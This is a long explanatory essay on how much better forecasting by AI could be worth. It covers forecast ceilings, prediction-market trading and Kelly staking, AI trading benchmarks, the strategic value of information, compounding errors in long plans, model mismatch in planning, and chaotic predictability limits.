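Some of the error in any forecast is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the available information. If trained people have already removed nearly all the rest, AI will level off slightly above them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools, because they expect the irreducible error in this field to be high and think people are already close to it.

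The 2026 results don't settle whether AI forecasting has reached a ceiling, because parity with humans is also what we would see if AI were still improving and just passing the human level. The prediction is also hard to test because "meaningfully" could refer to a few hundredths of a Brier point or to better decisions, which are very different standards.

An older study, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), gives some reason to expect a low limit on how accurate forecasts can get. It compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. The simplest football model gives every home team a 58% chance of winning, the rate at which home teams win overall. A slightly better model adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home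 team has won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, this model gives the home team a 70.5% chance.

The table shows how far each method's predictions of the winning margin typically missed. The last column gives skill, the share of the simplest model's squared error that each method removes.

| Method | Typical error in points | Skill over the simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0 |
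| Home advantage and recent results | 13.7 | 0.11 |
| Average of contestants' predictions | 13.4 | 0.15 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.16 |

The markets' error was only 3% smaller than that of the model with recent results, even though gamblers in Nevada alone bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008. Goel and colleagues concluded that the benefit of additional information diminishes steeply and that there may be severe limits to prediction. But the size of the gap depends on the unit, as it did for the power company, and the markets were about 50% better than the model when measured by skill.

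The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), a reply to Daniel Reeves, who had used the 2010 study to argue that AI may soon level off. The markets' 0.4-point advantage over the better model is half the 0.8 points gained by knowing which teams are playing and how good they are. Sports leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a game with an obvious winner. The 2010 study addresses this objection by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the market's advantage was still small, at 13.0 points against 13.5.

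Alexander's stronger evidence is that world events have already proved more predictable than sport. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The markets in the football data improved on that by about 0.04, while Metaculus' professionals improve on it by about 0.13 on their questions. Part of their improvement is easy to get, since 67% of yes/no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no", and a forecaster who knew only this could improve on 0.25 by about 0.03. Even so, a limit measured on football games can't be applied to geopolitics.

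The ceiling on forecast accuracy also depends on what information the forecaster can use. De Neufville describes an AI system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. Such a system can reduce uncertainty further than people can by using public facts that are too laborious for them to find.

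### What a small improvement would be worth

Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than top humans, and uses three analogies to guess where its improvement might stop. He makes each guess concrete by considering events that a prediction market gives a 50% chance, and estimating the average probability that the best possible AI would have given to those that do happen.

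If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study, the answer is 54%. If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, the answer is 56%. In chess, computers have kept improving since they first beat the world champion and can now give top players a handicap of more than two pawns. If the best human forecasters are similarly far from the limit, the answer is 62%.

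These estimates are very rough. Alexander says the conversions between scales are approximate and relied increasingly on AI, and progress in forecasting may not resemble progress in chess.

An average of 54% may sound nearly useless, but it allows individual forecasts to be much further from 50%. Suppose a calibrated AI says 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% will have had the higher forecast and 36% the lower one. The average probability the AI gave them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. In general, if *q* is the AI's forecast and *V* is the variance of its forecasts around 50%, the average is

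$$\frac{E[q^2]}{0.5} = 0.5 + 2V$$

An average of 54% therefore implies a variance of 0.02, so forecasts typically differ from the market by about 14 points. The Brier score falls by the same 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23, which is a skill score of 8% relative to the market.

Suppose a user can pay 50 to prevent a loss of 100. With only the market price, protecting and not protecting both cost 50 on average. With the AI's forecasts, the user pays 50 when the forecast is 64% and accepts an expected loss of 36 when it is 36%, for an average of 43. A perfect forecast would lower the average to 25. The AI's forecasts therefore save 7 of a possible 25, or 28% of the value of perfect information.

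The exact share depends on how the forecasts are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with the same variance, the share is about 23%. The table below assumes that they spread evenly on either side of 50%. These values are calculated from Alexander's percentages, which he did not convert into decision value.

| Average probability given to events that happen | Typical difference from the market | Brier skill over the market | Relative economic value, threshold 50% | Relative economic value, threshold 70% |
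|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 14 points | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 56% | 17 points | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 62% | 24 points | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

An 8% improvement in the Brier score gives a user whose threshold for acting is 50% about a quarter of the value of perfect information, because that threshold equals the market price. A user with a 70% threshold gets almost nothing from the same forecasts, because few of them exceed 70%.

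A skill of 8% over the market is plausible. On the 57 resolved market questions in ForecastBench, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, a skill of 17%. With so few questions, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 35%. Some of the platforms behind these questions may also be easier to beat than the market Alexander imagines, in which the dominant traders are at least as good as professional forecasters.

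The calculation covers only events that the market puts at 50%, but on half of ForecastBench's market questions the price is within 5 points of 0 or 100%. When the price is 3%, a calibrated AI can forecast 50% or more on at most 6% of such questions, so it will rarely change the decision of a user whose threshold for acting is 50%. If the user's threshold is near 3%, though, a forecast of 1% or 6% could change the decision.

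## Predicting against markets and opponents

In markets, games and negotiations, the value of a better prediction depends on other people as well as on the forecaster. Unlike a farmer who gets a better frost forecast, a trader who gets a better forecast profits at other people's expense, and only when the forecast differs from the market price in the right direction. In games and negotiations, the other side may also change its behavior once it knows that somebody can predict it.

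### The right side of the price

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. A trader's edge is the difference between the true probability and the probability implied by the price. If the true chance is 60%, someone who buys at 50 cents has an edge of 10 points and earns an average of 10 cents per contract. Someone who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

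Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use these numbers to show that the more accurate of two forecasters can lose money while the other makes a profit:

| | Probability | Distance from the truth | Expected Brier score | Bet | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 45% | 15 points | 0.2625 | Against the event | −10 cents |
| Second forecaster | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 | For the event | +10 cents |
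| Market price | 50% | 10 points | 0.25 | None | None |

The forecast determines which contract the trader buys, but the profit on that contract depends only on the price and the true probability. The second forecaster is badly overconfident but still picks the right side.

Both forecasters in this example are less accurate than the price. On a single yes/no question, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the price must be on the right side of the price. But over many questions, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market on average can still lose money by betting the same amount on each one.

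Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if an event happens. On nine of them, the true chance is 45% and the forecaster says 52%. On the tenth, the true chance and the forecast are both 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's by about 0.014. But buying one of each contract loses 5 cents on average on each of the nine and gains 40 cents on average on the tenth, for an expected overall loss of 5 cents.

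The remedy is to bet more where the disagreement is larger. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) work out how much more. If *p* is the forecast, *q* the price and *o* the outcome (1 or 0), a trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts makes a profit of

$$2(p-q)(o-q) = \big[(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the amount by which the forecast beats the price on the Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. A trader who beats the market's Brier score over a series of bets must therefore make money, before costs, by betting this way. In the ten-contract example, the nine small mistakes now lose about 2 cents in total, and the one large bet earns 32 cents.

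The formula also explains how the overconfident forecaster profits. The forecaster's score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the squared disagreement is 0.16, so the average profit is 8 cents. Gu and colleagues prove that every strategy that turns better scores into profit this reliably is essentially of the same kind and derives the size of each bet from the scoring rule.

Trading costs reduce this profit. If the contract for an event costs 52 cents and the contract against it costs 51, a trader should buy the first only if their forecast is above 52% and the second only if it is below 49%. A forecast between these thresholds has no value, even if it is more accurate than the price. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents, which can erase much of a small edge.

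### How small edges compound

A trader who reinvests the winnings has to decide how much to risk each time. In 1956, the engineer J. L. Kelly proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Yang and colleagues derive a simple version in which the trader spends a share *p* of their wealth on contracts for the event and the rest on contracts against it. Each dollar spent on contracts for the event buys 1/*q* of them, so wealth is multiplied by *p*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't.

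Most of these contracts cancel out, so the result is the same as staking a share (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of wealth on the event and keeping the rest in cash. If the true chance is 54% and the price is 50 cents, the trader stakes 8%. Wealth then has a 54% chance of rising by 8% and a 46% chance of falling by 8%.

If *p* is the true probability, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

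$$G = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\approx\; \frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

Expanding both logarithms for a small edge gives the approximation. The terms proportional to the edge cancel, so the first remaining term is proportional to the square of the edge. At even odds, a 4-point edge gives growth of 0.0016/0.5, or about 0.32% per bet. Over a thousand independent bets, this typically multiplies the stake by about 25, before fees and any effect of the bets on prices.

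| Edge when the price is 50 cents | Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | Typical multiple after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2% | 0.02% | 1.2 |
| 2 points | 4% | 0.08% | 2.2 |
| 4 points | 8% | 0.32% | 25 |
| 8 points | 16% | 1.29% | 380,000 |

Doubling the edge quadruples the growth rate of wealth, which compounds into a very large difference over many bets. A forecaster with a small edge therefore needs many chances to use it. A 4-point edge is worth hardly anything on a single bet, but it could make a forecaster rich if they can repeat the bet every hour.

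Even after a thousand bets, the trader with a 4-point edge has about an 11% chance of having less money than at the start. The calculation also assumes the bets are independent. If ten contracts always win or lose together, staking 8% of wealth on each amounts to a single bet of 80%. Losing that bet is so damaging that wealth typically shrinks by about a third per round, despite the edge.

A trader can also lose an edge by overestimating it. If the true chance is 54% and the trader believes it is 58%, the trader stakes 16% of their wealth instead of 8%, and their wealth doesn't grow. In general, the growth rate is the difference between the trader's average logarithmic score and the market's. In the summer of 2026, bots on Metaculus scored −0.26 against professional forecasters. If the professionals' forecasts had been market prices, Kelly bets against them would have shrunk the bots' wealth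 by roughly 0.26% per question.

Traders often protect themselves by staking only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. With a true edge of 4 points, a quarter of the recommended stake still gives 44% of the maximum growth rate. If the trader mistakenly believes this edge is 8 points, staking a quarter of the recommended amount grows wealth by 0.24% per bet, while staking the full amount gives no growth.

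To test how much the betting rule matters, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, applied different rules to the same set of past forecasts an AI system had made for Polymarket contracts. Betting $10 on every apparent edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Making each bet proportional to the apparent edge lost 55.5%. A rule that removed doubtful trades and then used quarter-Kelly stakes gained 15.9%.

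That gain came from only 42 trades and could easily be luck. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, and the largest disagreements with the market tended to be the largest mistakes. Betting in proportion to disagreement works well for a forecaster who beats the market but increases the losses of one who doesn't.

A forecaster needs a long record to find out which kind they are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that reliably detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's takes about 350 resolved forecasts. By a similar calculation, detecting a steady 4-point edge from profits would take about 1,200 equal-sized bets.

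### What AI traders have earned

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, compares AI forecasts with prices on Kalshi. Their main results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, was about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187. For each contract, the researchers simulated a $1 bet on whichever side GPT-5's forecast favoured. The bets returned an average of $0.943, a loss of nearly 6 cents each.

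The betting rule contributed to the loss because it put a full dollar on every contract, however little the forecast differed from the price. Gu and colleagues' formula would have bet almost nothing on most contracts where the two were close. When the researchers applied the same rule with the market's own prices as the forecasts, it returned 0.899, which is roughly what a bettor with no information of their own would get back. GPT-5's forecasts recovered a little under half of that loss, though the margins of error are wide. About three-quarters of the events were sports events, where forecasters have had little room to improve on simple models.

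Some models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still a long way off. In the last hours, traders reacted to news faster than the models did, and the market was then more accurate.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models also traded with real money on Polymarket from 9 February.

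| Model | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Return on Polymarket, last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

The average loss on Polymarket was about 1%, but this doesn't show that Polymarket was easier to beat than Kalshi. The models had half as much time to trade there, and they made 481 trades compared with 2,916 on Kalshi. They could also search all of Polymarket for opportunities, while on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list.

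On Kalshi, between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather. The models could search the web, but weather forecasts are public, so prices probably already reflected most of what they found. The models also sold more than half of their positions before the event was decided, each time at the lower selling price. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related bets failed together.

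The developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal. But as the ForecastBench results showed, few had beaten the market price by the summer of 2026. Evidence from trading is also mixed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two large groups of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group predicted the direction of prices well enough to profit from it, and the second did worse than comparable human traders.

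The stock market gave similar results in November. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models through past market periods 91 times. No run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to common types of stock would explain. The models bought the companies with the best news, but did just as well when Wang removed the headlines. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models might do better.

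Wang also shows how quickly public information loses its value to a trader. Wang tested a simple rule of buying shares for a day after good company news and betting against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. But many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the simulated trades relied on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times, the rule lost about 0.07% per trade. Wang could not measure any further gain from following a headline once an hour had passed since its publication.

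Gu and colleagues report that an AI forecaster using their betting rule made a profit on Kalshi, trading real money for a month. A month is a short test, and Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a much larger gain, which came from a company founder's own account.

### Why large profits run out

The founder of an AI company told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The company appears to be Preseen, whose bots also compete on Metaculus. Alexander believes the story but doesn't present trading records. People are also more likely to report successes like this than losses.

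Turning $35 into $2 million, a multiple of about 57,000, doesn't require extraordinary foresight. A trader with a 4-point edge at even odds and full Kelly stakes would typically do it in about 3,400 independent bets, or 16 a day for seven months. Alexander notes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week, which people can't do because each one takes them hours of research.

Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat the feat. The founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AI systems had also begun to compete for what was left.

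Growth slows because a trader can put only so much money into a mispriced contract before the price corrects. Alexander puts the limit at a few thousand dollars. If it is $4,000, a trader who stakes 8% of their wealth on each bet reaches the limit with $50,000. From then on, each bet with a 4-point edge earns an average of $320, however wealthy the trader becomes. Sixteen such bets a day would bring in about $1.9 million a year, but the trader's wealth would no longer double every few weeks.

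The trader's own purchases also move the price. If the price starts at 50 cents and rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 contracts bought, a trader who correctly puts the chance at 54% should stop buying at 54 cents, after 4,000 contracts. The average price paid is 52 cents, so the expected profit is 4,000 × 2 cents, or $80. Doubling the edge to 8 points would let the trader buy 8,000 contracts at an average expected profit of 4 cents, for a total of $320. The largest possible expected profit grows with the square of the edge, and having more money doesn't increase it.

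Other traders' losses limit the total profit available in a market. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most people on prediction markets are in effect betting against professionals. Multiplying $2 million by another 57,000 gives $114 billion, more than 200 times the total that ordinary Kalshi users had lost by July 2026. But new money keeps arriving. More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterm elections lost money on them, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

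The easiest prices to beat tend to be in markets with little money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated bets on Kalshi using poll-based election forecasts. None of the forecasting models would have made a profit on the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million, but one clearly beat the prices for individual House seats. Those contracts were six days old and accounted for less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's elections.

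Competition can remove an AI system's trading edge without making the system less skilled. If its forecasts improve every year but so do those of the systems it trades against, prices also become more accurate, and it may earn less each year. Its scores on a public benchmark would rise steadily while the decision value of its forecasts to their owner fell towards zero.

### Opponents who can randomise

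In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret and then reveal their choices together. One player, the predictor, wins $1 if they match and loses $1 if they don't. A predictor who guesses the other player's choice correctly with probability *a* wins that share of rounds and loses the rest, for an average profit of

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 60% therefore earns 20 cents per round, and perfect accuracy earns $1.

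The predictor's accuracy depends on how the opponent plays. Suppose the opponent repeats their previous choice only 40% of the time. A predictor who notices this can always guess a switch and be right in 60% of rounds. If the opponent tosses a coin instead, every predictor is right half the time and earns nothing. More data and computing power don't help unless they reveal how the coin will land.

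Some uncertainty about the weather is irreducible, but an opponent can also become less predictable on purpose, and may do so if a predictor wins too often. The predictor might therefore do better by exploiting only some of the opponent's habits, or by waiting until the stakes are high.

Randomising is free in matching pennies because heads and tails are equally good. When one option is better than another, the opponent also has to consider how often to use the better one. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty has the following chances of scoring:

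| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's strong side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weak side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the strong side | 70% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots to the weak side | 90% | 50% |

The kicker's best plan is to pick a side at random, with a two-thirds chance of picking the strong side. The chance of scoring is then about 77% whichever way the goalkeeper dives, so the goalkeeper gains nothing by learning the plan.

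Now suppose the goalkeeper can foresee every shot, even the random ones. The kicker can still score 70% of the time by always shooting to the strong side. Perfect foresight lowers the scoring rate by only about 7 percentage points, because the kicker has an option that works fairly well even when the goalkeeper knows it is coming. In matching pennies the opponent has no such option, so a player with the same foresight would win every round.

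### Information that hurts its holder

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, extra information cannot make a player who uses it well worse off on average, even if the opponent knows about it. The player could always ignore it, and the opponent can't profit from knowing that the player has it. Most dealings between people also let both sides gain or lose together, and in those, information can hurt the person who has it.

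In a 1990 paper, Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir analysed the value of information in strategic conflicts. A card game illustrates the problem. Two players guess the colour of a drawn card, which is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second player names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

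When neither player has seen the card, the second does best by naming the opposite colour to the first, since half a chance of $6 is better than a certain $2. Each player then expects $3. Here is what happens if the first player looks at the card:

| What the first player knows | What the second player believes | First player's expected payoff | Second player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
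| Nothing | The first player knows nothing | $3 | $3 |
| The colour | The first player knows nothing | $6 | $0 |
| The colour | The first player knows the colour | $2 | $2 |

If the look is secret, the first player names the right colour, the second contradicts it as before, and the first wins $6. But if the second player knows about the look, copying the first player's answer makes sense, and both get $2. The look is therefore worth $3 to the first player when it is secret and costs the first player $1 when it isn't.

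The first player would therefore pay to avoid looking at the card, if the second player could see that they hadn't looked. A promise to ignore the card would not be enough, because the first player could gain by breaking it. Skilled forecasters can face a similar problem when they trade. People who know that a forecaster has better information may refuse to trade or demand a better price, so a reputation for skill can reduce the forecaster's profits.

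Public information can also harm everyone at once. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that a forecast can destroy people's chance to insure each other. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one farmer earns 160 in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, while another earns the reverse. If they agree to share their income before they know which kind of year is coming, each is certain to get 100.

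If a perfect public forecast arrives before the farmers make the agreement, they lose this option. The farmer who is about to have a good year won't agree to share it, so each farmer faces an even chance of 160 or 40. If the farmers value wealth by its logarithm, that gamble is worth the same to them as a certain 80. The forecast therefore leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 20, unless it also helps them grow more. The forecast does no harm if they sign the agreement before it arrives.

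Hirshleifer also pointed out that private foreknowledge can be very profitable without producing anything. Someone who learns the coming year's weather slightly before everyone else can buy crops before their prices rise. The profit comes from the sellers, and the harvest stays the same size. A trader's income is therefore a poor measure of a forecast's benefit to society, although more accurate prices may help others make better decisions.

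### How much material better play is worth

Chess handicaps show roughly how much skill can make up for fewer resources, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces to make the game even. According to figures collected by Astral Codex Ten, when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Progress towards the third pawn has been a little slower than towards the first two, but not slow enough to show that the programs have reached a limit.

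Chess players usually count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side starts with material worth 39 pawns, excluding the king. After decades of improvement, a chess program can therefore make up for a shortage of about 6% of that material against the best humans. Alexander also asked Anthropic's model Fable how large a shortage perfect play could make up for. Its answer was a guess of three to five pawns, or about 8% to 13% of the starting material, but not a whole queen. This is weak evidence because Alexander could not follow the model's reasoning.

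The exchange rate depends on the opponent as well as the program. When a player is far enough behind in material, every move loses against perfect play. To win from such a position, a program needs its opponent to make mistakes, and it can improve its chances by predicting which positions a human will find difficult. A search that assumes perfect replies doesn't help find those positions, because it rates all the losing moves alike.

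The human can make such mistakes less likely by exchanging pieces of equal value, as players who are ahead in material often do. Exchanges make their advantage easier to use. With fewer pieces on the board, there is also less to calculate, and the program has fewer chances to find something the human has missed.

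## Long plans, chaotic systems and correcting course

A chess program makes dozens of moves in a game, and one bad move can lose it. Many other plans also depend on a series of steps going right. A more accurate forecast matters for a single decision only if it crosses the decision threshold. Small errors add up over a long plan, so the value of accuracy also depends on the number of steps and on whether the agent can correct its mistakes along the way.

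### How errors compound

Suppose a plan works only if every step goes right, and each step goes right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A plan with *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Success of a 20-step plan | Success of a 100-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 16 points to the shorter plan's success rate but more than 50 to the longer one's. The next table shows what happens to the 100-step plan each time the agent halves its error rate.

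| Average number of errors in 100 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.125 | 88% |

The first halving, from eight errors per plan to four, achieves almost nothing because four errors still ruin the plan. The last halvings add less and less because few errors remain. A halving helps most when the agent makes about one error per plan. This pattern depends on counting progress in halvings, which makes sense if each halving takes a similar effort. If progress is measured in percentage points of accuracy instead, returns are steepest at the end, where going from 99.9% to 100% adds nearly 10 percentage points to the success rate.

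*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the longest plan that an agent completes at least half the time. That length is about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth as large as the first, yet each makes the plan about ten times longer. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of tasks an AI system can finish keeps growing exponentially.

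Real agents' error rates change over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Models also made more mistakes when the record of their earlier answers contained planted errors. Those errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

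Evidence from longer and more varied tasks points the other way. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task, so agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies. This may be because agents fail early on the tasks they can't do, so the tasks still in progress are the ones that suit them.

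Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Its chance of completing a 100-step plan rises from 37% to 90%, as much as if it had made one-tenth as many errors in the first place.

### What an imperfect model costs a planner

Some reinforcement learning agents plan with a model that predicts the result of each action. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how far errors in that model can distort a plan's estimated value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains the lemma and improves on it.

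Suppose the agent can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ. The most it can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Suppose also that the model gets the rewards right but, at each step, puts a share δ of the probability on the wrong outcomes. According to the lemma, the error in the plan's estimated value is at most

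$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square appears because the model can go wrong at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each mistake can affect the rewards for about that many steps afterwards. If δ is 0.1%, the error is at most 0.09 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 9.9 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the largest possible error from 0.9% to 9.9% of the maximum total reward.

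For long plans or poor models, the lemma is too pessimistic. If δ is 2% and γ is 0.99, it allows an error of 198, although the total reward can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to double counting, because a prediction that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again in full at every later step. They prove that the largest possible error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

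or about 66 in this case. The model's errors have the same effect as a heavier discount. It is as if the agent had an extra 2% chance at each step of losing all future rewards.

An error in estimated value doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Lobel and Parr's worst case combines a state that gives a reward forever with a model that wrongly predicts the rewards will end. An agent in that state would badly underestimate its future reward, but it has no choice to make, so it has no regret. When there is a choice, an agent that takes the best plan according to its model can lose up to twice the error in estimated value.

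### Why a more accurate model can plan worse

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better plans. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models to predict the movement of a cart with a pole balanced on it, and 2,400 to predict the movement of a simulated running animal. Models that were more accurate on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data covering every kind of situation had little relationship to reward.

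Lambert and colleagues then took one good cart model and searched for small changes that would lead to bad plans without making its predictions less accurate. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly improved the model's accuracy score. The altered model led to much the same sequence of actions as the original, except for a mistake at one critical moment.

Such mismatches can arise because training rewards average accuracy, while a plan may depend on a few details. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts images. If its capacity is limited, it may learn the background, which fills most of the picture, and miss the small moving objects the agent needs to track.

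The planner's own search can make this worse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few situations where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Suppose a model rates 990 plans correctly but rates ten bad ones above all the rest. The model is right about 99% of the plans, but an agent that compares all 1,000 will choose one of the ten bad ones.

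More recent experiments have found similar mismatches in models that predict a compressed representation of the next image. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, gave three such models extra training. In a task that required moving between two rooms, prediction error fell by 93% with no measurable change in planning success. In a task that required pushing a block, the error fell by 40% and success rose from 90% to about 95%.

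Nearly all the improvement in the block task came from the first round of extra training. Four more rounds reduced the error by a further 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the block started where training data were sparse, success began at 80% and also stopped improving after the first round, so the task had not simply become too easy.

A smaller study, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), compared three models on the two-room task. Their prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate models were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate model was best by a wide margin when the goals were distant. In those cases, the other two finished further from the goal than random actions would have. Singh did not test whether models retrained from different random starting points would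 show the same pattern, so it may be specific to these three models.

Sometimes even a perfect model adds almost nothing. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a simulated robot arm imagine five steps ahead and choose the actions that would bring it closest to a target. When they replaced its learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, the arm succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away but only 41% with targets twenty steps away. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. Perfect prediction added only one percentage point there because the arm didn't look far enough ahead and measured its progress too crudely, by its closeness to the target. Closeness is a poor guide when the arm must first take a detour to grasp an object.

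These experiments compare models with each other, so they don't show that planning without a model would work as well. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveyed benchmarks and found none that compares, for each ability, a robot that predicts before acting with an otherwise similar robot that acts directly.

### Predictability horizons

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so every forecast eventually becomes useless. The predictability horizon is the time after which forecasts are no better than the base rate. If errors double every *D* days, the initial error is *δ*, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches *Δ*, the horizon is

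$$T = D\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would keep the forecast useful for about 20 days longer, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement in precision. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return to precision.

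Weather forecasts have improved slowly in this way. According to AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. Heninger and Johnson suspect that this steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. They put the limit for detailed forecasts at about 10 days. The formula may even overestimate how far ahead weather can be predicted, since errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

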